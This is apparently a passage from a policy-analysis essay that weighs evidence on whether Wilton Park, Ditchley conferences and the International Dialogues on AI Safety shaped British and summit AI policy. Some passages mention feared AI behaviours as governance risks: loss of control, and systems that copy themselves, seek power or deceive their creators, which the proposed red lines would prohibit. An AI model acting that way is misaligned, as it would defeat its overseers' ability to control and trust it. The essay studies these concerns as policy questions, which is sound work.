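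The agency's targets add to the confusion. In 2024/25 its target for partners to "confirm event achieved policy impact" after six months was 50%, and it reported 75%. The average impact score at six months was also 75%, but an average score doesn't show how many partners confirmed an impact. A year later the agency shortened the target's name to "Policy impact, six months after event" and reported 83%.

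The 70% benchmark comes from the survey's first year. Wilton Park can therefore use it to compare its recent events with its earlier ones, but not with other ways of spending the money or with what would have happened without a conference.

In 2025/26 all 12 of Wilton Park's themes scored between 82% and 86%, including subjects as different as trade, global health and conflict prevention. It seems more likely that people who enjoyed a conference give similar ratings whatever the subject than that Wilton Park is about equally influential on all of them. If so, the 86% for science and technology is weak evidence of influence on technology policy, and even weaker evidence of influence on AI policy.

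The results over time are also hard to interpret. In 2024/25 the average score was 75% at six months, 67% at 12 months and 73% at 24 months, which suggests that impact dipped after half a year. But among the 17 events surveyed at both six and 12 months, scores rose by an average of 25%. Both results can be correct because the overall averages come from different events. The following year, impact seemed to peak at 12 months rather than six. Wilton Park admits that it is still at an early stage of tracking the same events over two years. It had done so for 13 events by its 2025/26 report, and their average was 75%, eight points below the headline figure.

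### Why 83%, 41% and 92% can all be true

Wilton Park's feedback survey, which also includes a question about how frank the event was, is separate from its impact survey. In 2025/26, 92% of feedback survey respondents agreed that their event had shared new knowledge, and 41% agreed that it had "helped inform policy or programmatic change". The surveys differ in several ways, which may explain the apparent conflict between this 41% and the impact survey's 83%.

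Respondents to the feedback survey answered yes or no to a single statement about policy, while the impact score averages several ratings. Someone might rate a conference highly for its contacts and knowledge and still truthfully answer no to the policy statement.

The surveys also largely cover different events. The feedback figures are for events held between April 2025 and March 2026. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Wilton Park also ran surveys six and 24 months after events. The six-month surveys covered events held between about October 2024 and July 2025, and the 24-month surveys covered events held in 2023 or early 2024. Only events from the first few months of 2025/26 could appear in both sets of figures.

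The timing of the feedback survey may also matter. If Wilton Park sends it soon after an event, as hosts usually do, few participants will have had time to change anything. A low score then and a higher one a year later would be consistent with slow influence.

Most people (92%) learned something, but fewer than half (41%) thought it had helped to inform a change. This is roughly what we would expect from the four premises, since learning something is only one of them. The 41% is a generous measure of policy influence because it includes changes to programmes. A charity that redesigned a training course after a conference could answer yes, even if no government had acted.

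The proportion answering yes to the policy question fell from 60% in 2023/24 to 44% and then 41%, while the impact score rose. The reports do not explain the fall. The kind of events may have changed, different people may have responded, or the events may have become less useful to policymakers. An agency that wants to show its influence on policy should probably be more worried by the fall than pleased by the 83%.

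### Who answers, and compared with what

The feedback survey covered 51 of the 65 events and had an average response rate of 62%. If the events were of similar size, just under half of all participants answered it. About one in five of all participants is known to have answered yes to the policy question.

People who found an event useful may be more willing to fill in a form about it. Among the 51 events, the true share would be about 25% if everyone who did not reply would have answered no, and about 63% if they would all have answered yes. Neither extreme is likely. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the impact survey. The problem could also be worse there, because someone who barely remembers a conference two years later has little reason to reply.

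Respondents judge influence from memory, and some have an interest in the answer. Wilton Park surveys partners as well as participants, and a partner who helped pay for an event will not want to tell colleagues that nothing came of it. Respondents may also understate the host's influence, since an official may use an idea and forget where it came from. Flattery seems the greater risk, though, when the host asks the questions.

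A survey of participants cannot show what similar people would have done without the event. Befani points out that comparison groups are hard to find for a single policy, but Wilton Park holds dozens of events a year and may already have part of one. The first round of the Priorities Fund attracted more than 40 bids, and the fund went on to support 27 events. An evaluator could compare what happened to the policies behind the successful and unsuccessful bids. The comparison would be imperfect, because the Foreign Office chose bids partly for their expected impact and some rejected meetings may have gone ahead with other money. Looking at bids that narrowly succeeded or failed would improve it.

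Besides surveys, Wilton Park lists interviews, contribution analysis and outcome harvesting among its methods. According to the UK government guidance, contribution analysis requires an evaluator to assess other possible causes, and outcome harvesting starts from a change and works backwards, including a step to substantiate it. These methods are suitable, but the case studies in the annual reports are mainly a short description and a favourable quotation, with no discussion of other causes. If Wilton Park has analysed other causes, publishing that analysis would strengthen its claims far more than another rise in the score.

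### Four cases outside AI

Nick Hopkinson, a former acting chief executive, claims that many of Wilton Park's discussions had policy outcomes. In *Wilton Park*, he also complains that people have too often judged the institution by its cost. The most specific public evidence comes from a few cases that the agency has chosen to present. It held 608 policy events in the seven years to March 2026, so these cases could show that some conferences matter, but not how often they do.

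In 2015 Wilton Park, the Swiss foreign ministry and the Institute for Human Rights and Business held a meeting on human rights and major sporting events. William Rook, chief executive of the Centre for Sport and Human Rights, credits the meeting with having "kick-started a process that eventually led to" the centre's launch. The timing fits, and Rook is a named witness well placed to know the centre's history, but there is no matching text.

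The main rival explanation is that the centre would have been set up anyway. Wilton Park says the meeting was meant to build consensus around an international organisation for this purpose, so the idea already existed. The two partners could also have pursued it elsewhere, at a time when abuses of migrant workers in Qatar before the 2022 World Cup were drawing wide criticism. The meeting may well have sped up the centre's creation or won it better support. But the centre is an organisation rather than a government decision, so helping to create it would be at most a first step towards influencing policy.

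The second case concerns interfaith dialogue. After a Wilton Park meeting in February 2025, a participant discussed related issues with parliamentarians and religious leaders at a conference in Rome that June. The participant told Wilton Park that recommendations from its summary document "were picked up in the Rome Communiqué". This account describes a participant taking the discussion to the people preparing a text, a link that is usually missing.

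The claim about the text should be easy to check, but Wilton Park does not quote any recommendation beside the passage that supposedly came from it. A general resemblance would be weak evidence, because many interfaith meetings recommend similar things, such as education and protection for minorities. Wilton Park also ran a closed session at the Rome conference in June, which might explain any matching wording better than the February meeting does. The witness is anonymous, and the claim remains plausible but unproven.

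The strongest testimony comes from Aidan Liddle, a British official, about a UN General Assembly resolution on security in outer space. Liddle told Wilton Park that its dialogues ran through Britain's whole diplomatic campaign, helping to work out a coherent approach and win support against Russian and Chinese opposition. "We couldn't have done it without you," Liddle wrote. The testimony is strong because a named official from the government that ran the campaign explains how the meetings helped and says it could not have succeeded without them.

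The quotation is also a testimonial from an employee of the ministry that owns Wilton Park. Britain would presumably have lobbied other countries through its embassies anyway, and Liddle does not identify a government that changed its vote. A statement from an official in one of the governments the campaign was meant to persuade would be better evidence. Still, the quotation is better evidence of influence than the impact score, because an investigator could follow it up.

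The biodiversity principles that Creagh launched are the clearest case of a conference supplying words, because the event produced the document itself. But Defra, the minister's own department, was a partner in the event and could perhaps have written similar principles without it. The conference may also have added the agreement of participants from 14 countries, which would have made the principles more respectable. That would count as influence on policy only if some government then treated biodiversity differently.

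### Track two dialogue and the Pugwash conferences

Research on track two dialogue gives some help in judging when private talks are likely to matter. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) draw on this research and on comparable past events to advise organisers of talks between American and Chinese AI experts. They conclude that international networks of experts "seem to have been helpful" in promoting cooperation on nuclear arms control. This caution is warranted because these networks worked alongside official negotiators and powerful national interests.

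The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. Guest and colleagues mention this as a precedent for talks in which one group has closer official ties than another, not as proof that Pugwash changed policy.

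A participant with close ties to government, such as a scientist who advises ministers, can take ideas straight back, but may feel less free to depart from the official line. Other guests will then find it harder to tell a personal opinion from a government message. Independent participants can think aloud more easily, but may have nobody to report to.

Admirers of Pugwash often credit it with helping to prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The timing fits, and scientists were well qualified to discuss how governments could detect a test. They may have made a treaty easier to design once leaders wanted one, which would count as influence. But the Cuban missile crisis the year before had given both superpowers a strong reason of their own to reduce the danger, so the treaty does not show that private talks can create political will.

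To make dialogues more productive, Guest and colleagues recommend that participants work together on technical questions rather than negotiate, and that they understand the limits of one another's influence at home. Repeated meetings can strengthen relationships, and inviting new people creates more of them. Wilton Park has held an annual conference on nuclear non-proliferation for 25 years, which lets relationships develop in a way that a single conference on AI does not. Organisers can also publish a short account of a dialogue, so that people in each country know that experts in the other share their concerns.

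These recommendations for organisers are based on past cases and the judgement of people who favour such talks, not on measured effects. The paper also warns that talks can backfire. Officials may regard them as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and participants may lose credibility at home for meeting a rival. Discussion of what powerful AI could do might persuade some guests that their country should build it faster. That would also be influence by the definition used here, though organisers would be unlikely to report it.

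## Ditchley's February 2023 conference and British AI policy

Ditchley held its conference on AI and creative destruction on 23 and 24 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and just over eight months before Britain opened the world's first AI Safety Institute. The guests included the institute's future chair and one of its founders. If a residential policy conference has changed a government's position on AI, this one is probably the best-documented candidate.

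British AI policy certainly changed in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes the 2022 policy as leaving existing regulators to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. By the end of 2023, the government had a public body to test the most advanced models and had hosted a summit about their dangers. It is much less clear that the two-day conference at Ditchley made any difference to these changes.

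### What the guests proposed

In the Ditchley Foundation's note, the director set out 15 "recommendations and ideas", five of them phrased as questions. The boldest was for government-controlled laboratories to do the riskiest AI work. Some guests feared that researchers might create artificial general intelligence by accident, or take a step towards it that ran out of control and damaged the internet. Under the same heading, the director recorded the dispute about whether such AI might be only three years away. The case for the laboratories therefore rested partly on a forecast that other scientists at the conference did not share.

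Guests also suggested an early law requiring companies to disclose safety information. Someone proposed modelling a regulator on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, but others were sceptical.

Developers train a large language model on data rather than writing it line by line, so nobody can audit its code as they would ordinary software. Guests asked how to check such models step by step, and what tests would give early warning that people were losing control. One proposal was to make developers liable for harm, which might encourage them to carry out the checks. Another was to audit at three levels: the company, the model and the product built on it.

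Guests asked whether governments should guarantee national access to clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips, and whether they should train "sovereign" models that reflect national values. The guests also wanted politicians and officials to learn quickly what AI models could do, though the director recorded no method for teaching them.

The conference's advice was that Britain could not expect to win a technological race, but might gain more international power by supporting a multilateral effort and using its strength in AI to bargain, for example with the European Union. Guests thought Britain was quickly losing its chance to shape the industry.

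The 15 ideas do not include the call for a slowdown, which no one expected to succeed. The director attributed the call to guests who thought governments could not yet regulate generative AI effectively.

In its terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation assigned one working group to information systems, intellectual property and liability, another to the future of work, and a third to relations between government, companies and society. On paper, at least, safety testing was not the main subject. The organisers had already written that governments lagged behind companies in assessing what these models would mean, so guests who said the same may have been agreeing with their hosts.

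### Guests with a part in AI policy

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce on 18 June 2023, according to Tech Monitor, which cites his own announcement. The government had set it up to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Hogarth agreed to sell his interests in AI companies. He remained chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the UK government's announcement, and when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

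Matt Clifford came to Ditchley as head of Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. He already chaired ARIA, the government's agency for funding ambitious research. According to TIME, he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and later led negotiations at the Bletchley summit. He later advised the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI and left that role at the end of July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

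The guest list describes Nitarshan Rajkumar only as a doctoral student at Cambridge, which seems incomplete. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he left government in August 2024 after two years as an adviser to the technology department and its predecessor. He was therefore probably working for the government when he went to Ditchley, which would make five government guests rather than four. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, credits him with co-founding the institute and co-creating the summit and Britain's supercomputing programme.

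Angela McLean's title on the list is also misleading. She became Government Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2023, and in February she was still chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. Blake Bower was a director in DSIT, the technology department that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created that month. The other two government guests were Kata Escott, who ran the Cabinet Office's science and technology strategy office, and James Lawson, a special adviser there.

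Jack Clark of Anthropic and Connor Leahy of Conjecture do not appear to have taken government posts. Anthropic later let the institute test its models, and Clark praised the institute for moving as fast as a start-up.

Two people central to the new policy are not on the list. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the government's work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*. Sam Cannicott led the Office for AI, which was responsible for the March 2023 white paper and was helping to set up the taskforce, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Bower worked in the same department as Cannicott and could have passed on what he heard, but nothing public shows that he did.

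### From the conference to Bletchley

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 February | Ditchley holds its conference |
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models in an update to its security strategy |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
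| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | AI scientists and company heads publish a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 7 September | Ministers rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
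| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The taskforce's purpose changed during these months. In April the government wanted it to "ensure sovereign capabilities" and to spread the use of safe and reliable models, largely for the sake of economic growth. By June ministers were putting safety research first, as the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* shows. They chose the name it took in September to acknowledge its role in evaluating the most advanced systems, according to a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2023).

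The white paper fell between these two positions. In it, the government acknowledged that foundation models needed careful attention but judged that specific rules for them would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

### Which proposals the government took up

| Proposal in the note | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled laboratories for the riskiest work | Set up an institute to test models that companies build | Done differently |
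| Compulsory safety disclosure | Relied on voluntary agreements | Not done |
| Testing and benchmarks | Made this the institute's main job | Done |
| National computing capacity | Paid for supercomputers, but left the leading models to companies | Partly done |
| Educating policymakers | Hired AI researchers into government | Done differently |
| A multilateral role for Britain | Hosted Bletchley and co-chaired the Seoul summit | Done |
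| Liability for developers | Passed no general law on it | Not done |

Testing is the closest match. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Its researchers can find dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe.

The institute is very different from a government-controlled laboratory. Officials first asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and its developer's most valuable asset. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request once it became clear that testers could do most of what they wanted through a chat interface. Companies promised not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. A tester might therefore ask about a harmless virus to find out whether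 a model could help with a dangerous one. The riskiest work stayed inside the companies, although some guests at Ditchley had not wanted it there.

Compulsory disclosure is the clearest mismatch between the conference and British policy. The Labour Party, whose lead on AI policy was a guest at Ditchley, won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Its government had not delivered this by late 2026. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as still struggling to agree how far the rules should go. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the law, including the lack of statutory access to models and of requirements for safety evidence before release, incident reporting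 and liability.

The government thus came closest to adopting the proposals that companies could accept voluntarily. The conference may not have influenced this, since ministers had their own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, including investment and access to models.

The matches are also less impressive than they look in the table. If each of the note's 15 ideas had an independent one-in-five chance of resembling something the government did that year anyway, the chance of at least one match would be about 96%, and three matches would be typical. Several ideas were so broad that almost any government response to ChatGPT would have matched them.

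### Timing

All the decisions in the timeline came after the conference, so the case passes the first test. But the government announced the taskforce only 17 days after the conference ended, in a strategy that several departments had to agree on. Officials had probably been working on the idea before they went to Ditchley. Someone could have added a line at the last minute, but only the drafts would show it.

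The proposal on national computing has a similar problem. An independent review of Britain's computing needs published its recommendations on 6 March, but the review had begun in 2022, before the conference, so the idea for it cannot have come from Ditchley.

The change of emphasis towards safety is a better candidate because it came later. But if the conference had alarmed officials enough to change policy, one might expect some sign of this in the white paper five weeks later or in the taskforce's original purpose. Instead, the government called regulation premature in March and emphasised sovereign capability and adoption in April. Its tone changed most sharply in late May and June, after others had given it several reasons to worry.

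### Matching words

The phrase "sovereign capabilities" appears in both the conference note and the government's April announcement. This is weak evidence of influence, because British officials had long used similar language about defence and technology. The phrase appears in the note as part of a suggestion that governments should define it, so the note seems an unlikely source for a policy of having such capabilities.

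Alternatively, the Ditchley Foundation's note could have borrowed from the government's plans. The note has no precise publication date, and the title it gives McLean suggests that it may have been finished weeks after the conference, when the director could have read those plans.

The shared term "foundation model" is no better as evidence. Ditchley used it in the conference's title and the government used it in the taskforce's name, but Stanford researchers had popularised it in 2021, and Ditchley had recommended their paper to its guests.

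The more unusual details of the note and the government's policy do not match. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, gave its chair delegated authority and obtained early access to companies' models. The note contains none of these plans, although it mentions that outsiders had little access to the main private laboratories. It calls for a "global approach and global fora" but does not propose a summit. The government did not adopt the note's most distinctive ideas, such as state-controlled laboratories or a personal open-source AI agent for every citizen.

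### Who credits the conference

No participant, official or Ditchley publication appears to have publicly credited the conference with the taskforce, the summit or the institute. In *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2022-2023*, Ditchley's trustees wrote that the conference had put Ditchley "at the centre of the urgent debate". A year later, the foundation said it had been "ahead of the curve". Both claims are about Ditchley's position in a discussion, and neither identifies a decision that changed.

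Ditchley has not claimed that it helped to create the AI Safety Institute. As a charity that raises money for its programme, it would presumably want donors to know if it had. Its silence is to its credit, and is also mild evidence that it played no such role.

Other accounts credit different people. When Rajkumar left government, Clifford praised him for the growth in the state's AI expertise, and Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Neither man mentioned Ditchley, though all three had been there. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended Bletchley, credits Sunak with the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations before the event, lists six partner organisations, including the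 Royal Society and techUK, but not Ditchley.

None of these people was trying to trace every influence, and a short tribute on social media is too brief to cover a conference held 18 months earlier. Ritchie and colleagues do try to explain the policy in their history, but their account of 2022 to 2024 does not mention Ditchley. The Ditchley Rule does not explain these omissions, because it would allow Hogarth or Bower to say that the conference had changed their minds.

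Even so, the lack of public testimony should only slightly lower confidence that the conference affected the taskforce. Suppose an investigator initially put the probability of an effect at 20%. If a real effect would have led to public testimony 30% of the time, and a conference with no effect would have been wrongly credited 3% of the time, finding no testimony lowers the probability to about 15%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as people rarely credit a conference in public.

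### Other explanations

GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after the conference, and anyone could try it, so even officials who knew nothing about Ditchley could see that AI was improving quickly. The March letter, which Hogarth signed, and the May statement then brought fear of advanced AI into public debate. MPs and peers cited these developments when they argued that the white paper was already out of date.

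Sunak's meeting with the three company heads is the strongest rival explanation for the turn towards safety. According to TIME, Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning and got them to agree to give the government early access to their models. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead such a summit. The accounts differ on whose idea the summit was, but in both, the people at the meeting had the power to make decisions.

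TIME's two anonymous sources recalled Sunak asking at that meeting why the three had signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement didn't become public until six days later. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The evidence for the agreement on access is stronger, because Sunak announced it in a speech in June.

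The idea of a summit was also older than the conference. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain host a global meeting on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. Guests who wanted Britain to lead a multilateral effort in 2023 were repeating a suggestion the government had received five years earlier.

Existing friendships and working relationships could explain the appointments, since people in this small field had plenty of chances to meet outside the conference. Hogarth had written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018 with another guest, the investor Nathan Benaich, according to Wikipedia's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). Benaich was also a Ditchley donor in the year of the conference. Clifford already held a government post and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies.

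Ditchley also tries to invite people who are likely to become influential. A host that does this well can always point to guests who later became important, even if its conferences have no effect. Hogarth had been writing about AI and national power since 2018, which is a good reason both for Ditchley to invite him and for a prime minister to appoint him.

Ditchley's defenders can reply that the conference could still have had influence under some of these explanations. Officials who had spent two days with Clark, Leahy and scientists from Oxford may have understood GPT-4 faster and been readier to advise Sunak when he became interested. This is the best argument for the conference, and it fits the note's plea to educate policymakers. But de Zoete and Cannicott did much of the work without having been guests, so attending was not necessary. The argument needs evidence that Bower, McLean or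 another official who attended gave advice that their colleagues would not have given.

### How far the case goes

There is almost no evidence that the conference created the AI Safety Institute beyond the order of events and the guest list. The claim that it turned the taskforce towards safety is only slightly better supported, given the government's position in March and April and the stronger causes that followed. The lack of a disclosure law also counts against the idea that the government simply carried out the note.

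It is quite likely that the conference taught some officials something, but nothing public shows that this changed what the government did.

If the conference influenced policy, it most plausibly did so by introducing Hogarth to officials. He spent two days in the same house as several of them, less than four months before his appointment. If one of them first met him there and later suggested him as chair, the conference may have affected who led the taskforce, and perhaps how cautious it became. But Clifford could equally well have suggested him, and Hogarth might already have been under consideration.

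A researcher could settle this with fairly little work. Bower and McLean could say whether they already knew Hogarth, and the government's files should show who put his name forward and when officials first drafted the plan for a taskforce. Finding the files may take longer than it would have in 2023. Andy Burnham's government abolished the technology department in July 2026 and divided its work on AI between the Cabinet Office and a new business department, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, so the researcher would probably need to ask both.

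## The scientists' dialogue at Ditchley Park and the summit agendas

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety brought experts from China, North America, Britain and the rest of Europe to Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023. On 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley, 19 participants published a joint statement. The dialogue is probably the best case for testing whether a private meeting has changed an AI summit's agenda, because anyone can compare the statement with what the summit produced.

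Four scientists convened the dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. The non-profit research organisation FAR AI organised and facilitated the event in partnership with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*.

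*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists the signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. Most of the others were at Western universities or non-profits. No signatory came from a government ministry or from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but Sana Khareghani had once run the British government's Office for AI, and Karine Perset worked on AI policy at the OECD. An official could also have attended without signing.

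### Was it a Ditchley conference?

The dialogue was almost certainly a residential policy conference. The four scientists convened it and FAR AI ran it, so Ditchley was less a host in the usual sense than a partner that provided the house and perhaps helped with the design. In its own accounts, the foundation says it "convened" the dialogue, which is a larger role than the press release gives it.

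The signed statement also commits its signatories to a position, unlike the notes on Ditchley's own conferences. Signing it did not break the Ditchley Rule, because the signatories revealed what they believed but not who had argued for it. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the Chinese participants wanted a stronger or weaker text, or what the group dropped to reach agreement.

The format closely followed the advice of Guest and colleagues, whose paper on such dialogues came out the same day as the statement. One of them, Fynn Heide, signed the statement and was the dialogue's press contact. The group recommends keeping individual remarks confidential and then considering a public readout, and suggests meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Ditchley was an odd choice by that standard because it focuses on democratic alliances, and the dialogues have since met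 elsewhere. The scientists and FAR AI therefore deserve most of the credit for any influence on the summit.

### What the scientists asked for

The scientists wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any AI model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. They wanted governments to be able to see who had the most powerful systems. The statement set no threshold, and a capability threshold is awkward to apply because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

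They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate the security and safety of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in tests and after release. A regulator could then compare the predictions with the results to see how well a company understood its own model.

The boldest demand was for red lines, limits that no AI system may cross. Operators would have to shut down any system that crossed one immediately, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that their models would not cross a red line, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The statement did not define the red lines or explain how anyone would shut down every copy of an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

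Finally, the scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. All four conveners had also co-authored a paper, published on 24 October, that made a very similar demand, so if a government had adopted the one-third target, it would have been hard to tell which text had influenced it.

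The statement appeared in slightly different English and Chinese versions. In English, the signatories believe AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese wording is closer to "will pose". Scientists at Chinese institutions signed a text at least as alarming as the one their Western colleagues read.

### What officials had settled before the scientists met

The summit's agenda cannot have come from the dialogue. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and the government published its five objectives on 4 September, more than six weeks before anyone arrived at Ditchley Park. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), these were:

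- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models
- a process for international collaboration
- safety measures for individual organisations
- areas for joint research, including testing and standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI could be used for good

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China to the summit, so the invitation did not result from the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley Park, which came later. A successful meeting between Chinese and Western scientists may still have reassured officials that the invitation was sensible.

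The dialogue's organisers probably took some of the shared wording from the summit. They wanted the dialogue to build "a shared understanding of risks from advanced AI systems", which is very close to the summit's first objective. They also wanted to inform talks between governments, so they had good reason to use the government's language.

The dialogue could still have affected what governments did under these headings. The scientists left Ditchley Park on 20 October, so they had 12 days to talk to officials before the summit opened. The published statement was much less likely to have an effect. By 31 October the government had released its discussion paper on AI risks, seven companies had published their safety policies, and diplomats must have nearly finished the declaration that governments agreed to the next day.

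Later accounts make the two events seem closer than they were. The website of the dialogue series, IDAIS, dates the first meeting to 31 October, the day the statement came out. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels places the scientists at Bletchley Park rather than Ditchley Park. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host a later dialogue.

### The statement and the Bletchley texts compared

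| What the scientists asked for | What came out of Bletchley | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models | Nothing | Not adopted |
| Independent audits | Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models | Partly adopted, but voluntary |
| Proof of safety before release | A suggestion for later summits to discuss | Deferred |
| Red lines with mandatory shutdown | A suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have an off-switch | Much weaker, and deferred |
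| A third of research spending on safety | Nothing | Not adopted |
| An international coordination process | Further summits in South Korea and France | Partly adopted, but already an objective |
| A global network of safety institutions | Support for an international research network, and Britain's AI Safety Institute | Partly adopted |

Two of the eight "more ambitious policies" that the Bletchley summit left for later meetings closely resemble the statement from Ditchley Park. Participants suggested that models "must be proven to be safe before they are deployed", perhaps once they reached certain capability thresholds, and that governments test models early in training. Russell had put the first idea more bluntly in the press release, saying that developers who could not show that their systems were safe could not build or deploy them, "Full stop."

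The UK government did not record who made these suggestions. Bengio was at Bletchley and had publicly called for developers to demonstrate safety, so he could have raised the idea there without visiting Ditchley. The ideas were also familiar. Guest and colleagues listed proposals that a dialogue might discuss, including licences for the largest training runs and safety tests before release, but drew them from papers other researchers had published earlier in 2023. A common source would explain the resemblance as well as influence would.

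The summit left out or postponed every compulsory measure in the scientists' statement. Governments also avoided the term "existential risk" in the Bletchley Declaration, though they did acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

### Bengio's report on the science

If the dialogue influenced the Bletchley summit, it most likely did so through the scientific report that governments agreed to support on 2 November. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report less than two weeks after the dialogue he had convened. Sunak had publicly proposed such a report on 26 October, six days after the scientists left Ditchley Park, so one of them could have suggested it privately before then.

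But the scientists did not ask for a report in their statement, and others did. In its summary of the 24 events held before the summit, the UK government described "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment" of the world's evidence on AI risk and said Britain would be well placed to lead one. However, officials last updated the summary five days after Sunak's speech, so they may have emphasised a request that ministers had already decided to grant.

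Bengio's appointment is also easy to explain without the Ditchley meeting. He was among the world's most eminent AI scientists and belonged to a UN scientific advisory body. He had also joined the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce in September, so British officials already knew him.

Bengio could not use the report to promote the dialogue's demands under its terms. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), his job was to summarise existing research without making policy or regulatory recommendations. Governments that attended the summit, including China's, could appoint representatives to an advisory panel. Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all later became advisers to the report, so the four conveners have kept working together on an official project. The dialogue may have made that easier. If so, it influenced how the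 report was produced rather than the decision to produce one.

### From Beijing to Shanghai

The scientists' dialogue became a series with its own organisation. Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the first dialogue, founded the Safe AI Forum to run the later ones. The forum became independent of FAR AI in the second half of 2024, according to FAR AI's page on the project, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

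| Dialogue | Main proposals | Next summit | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Specific red lines for AI development | Seoul, May 2024 | Companies promised to set their own risk thresholds |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international safety body, safety cases and research funds | Paris, February 2025 | None of the three adopted |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable red lines, required safety testing and safer designs | New Delhi, February 2026 | No binding red lines |

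In Beijing, the scientists added the definitions missing from the first statement. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and ByteDance's head of research. On the second day, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement but doesn't name them. This is weak evidence of support, since it is easy to express enthusiasm to such an eminent delegation.

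Chinese leaders were already using similar language. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, records that Premier Li Qiang described human control of AI as a red line at Davos that January, two months before the Beijing dialogue. He spoke after the Ditchley Park meeting, so the first statement could in theory have contributed to his remark. But "red line" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics, so the shared wording is only weak evidence of influence.

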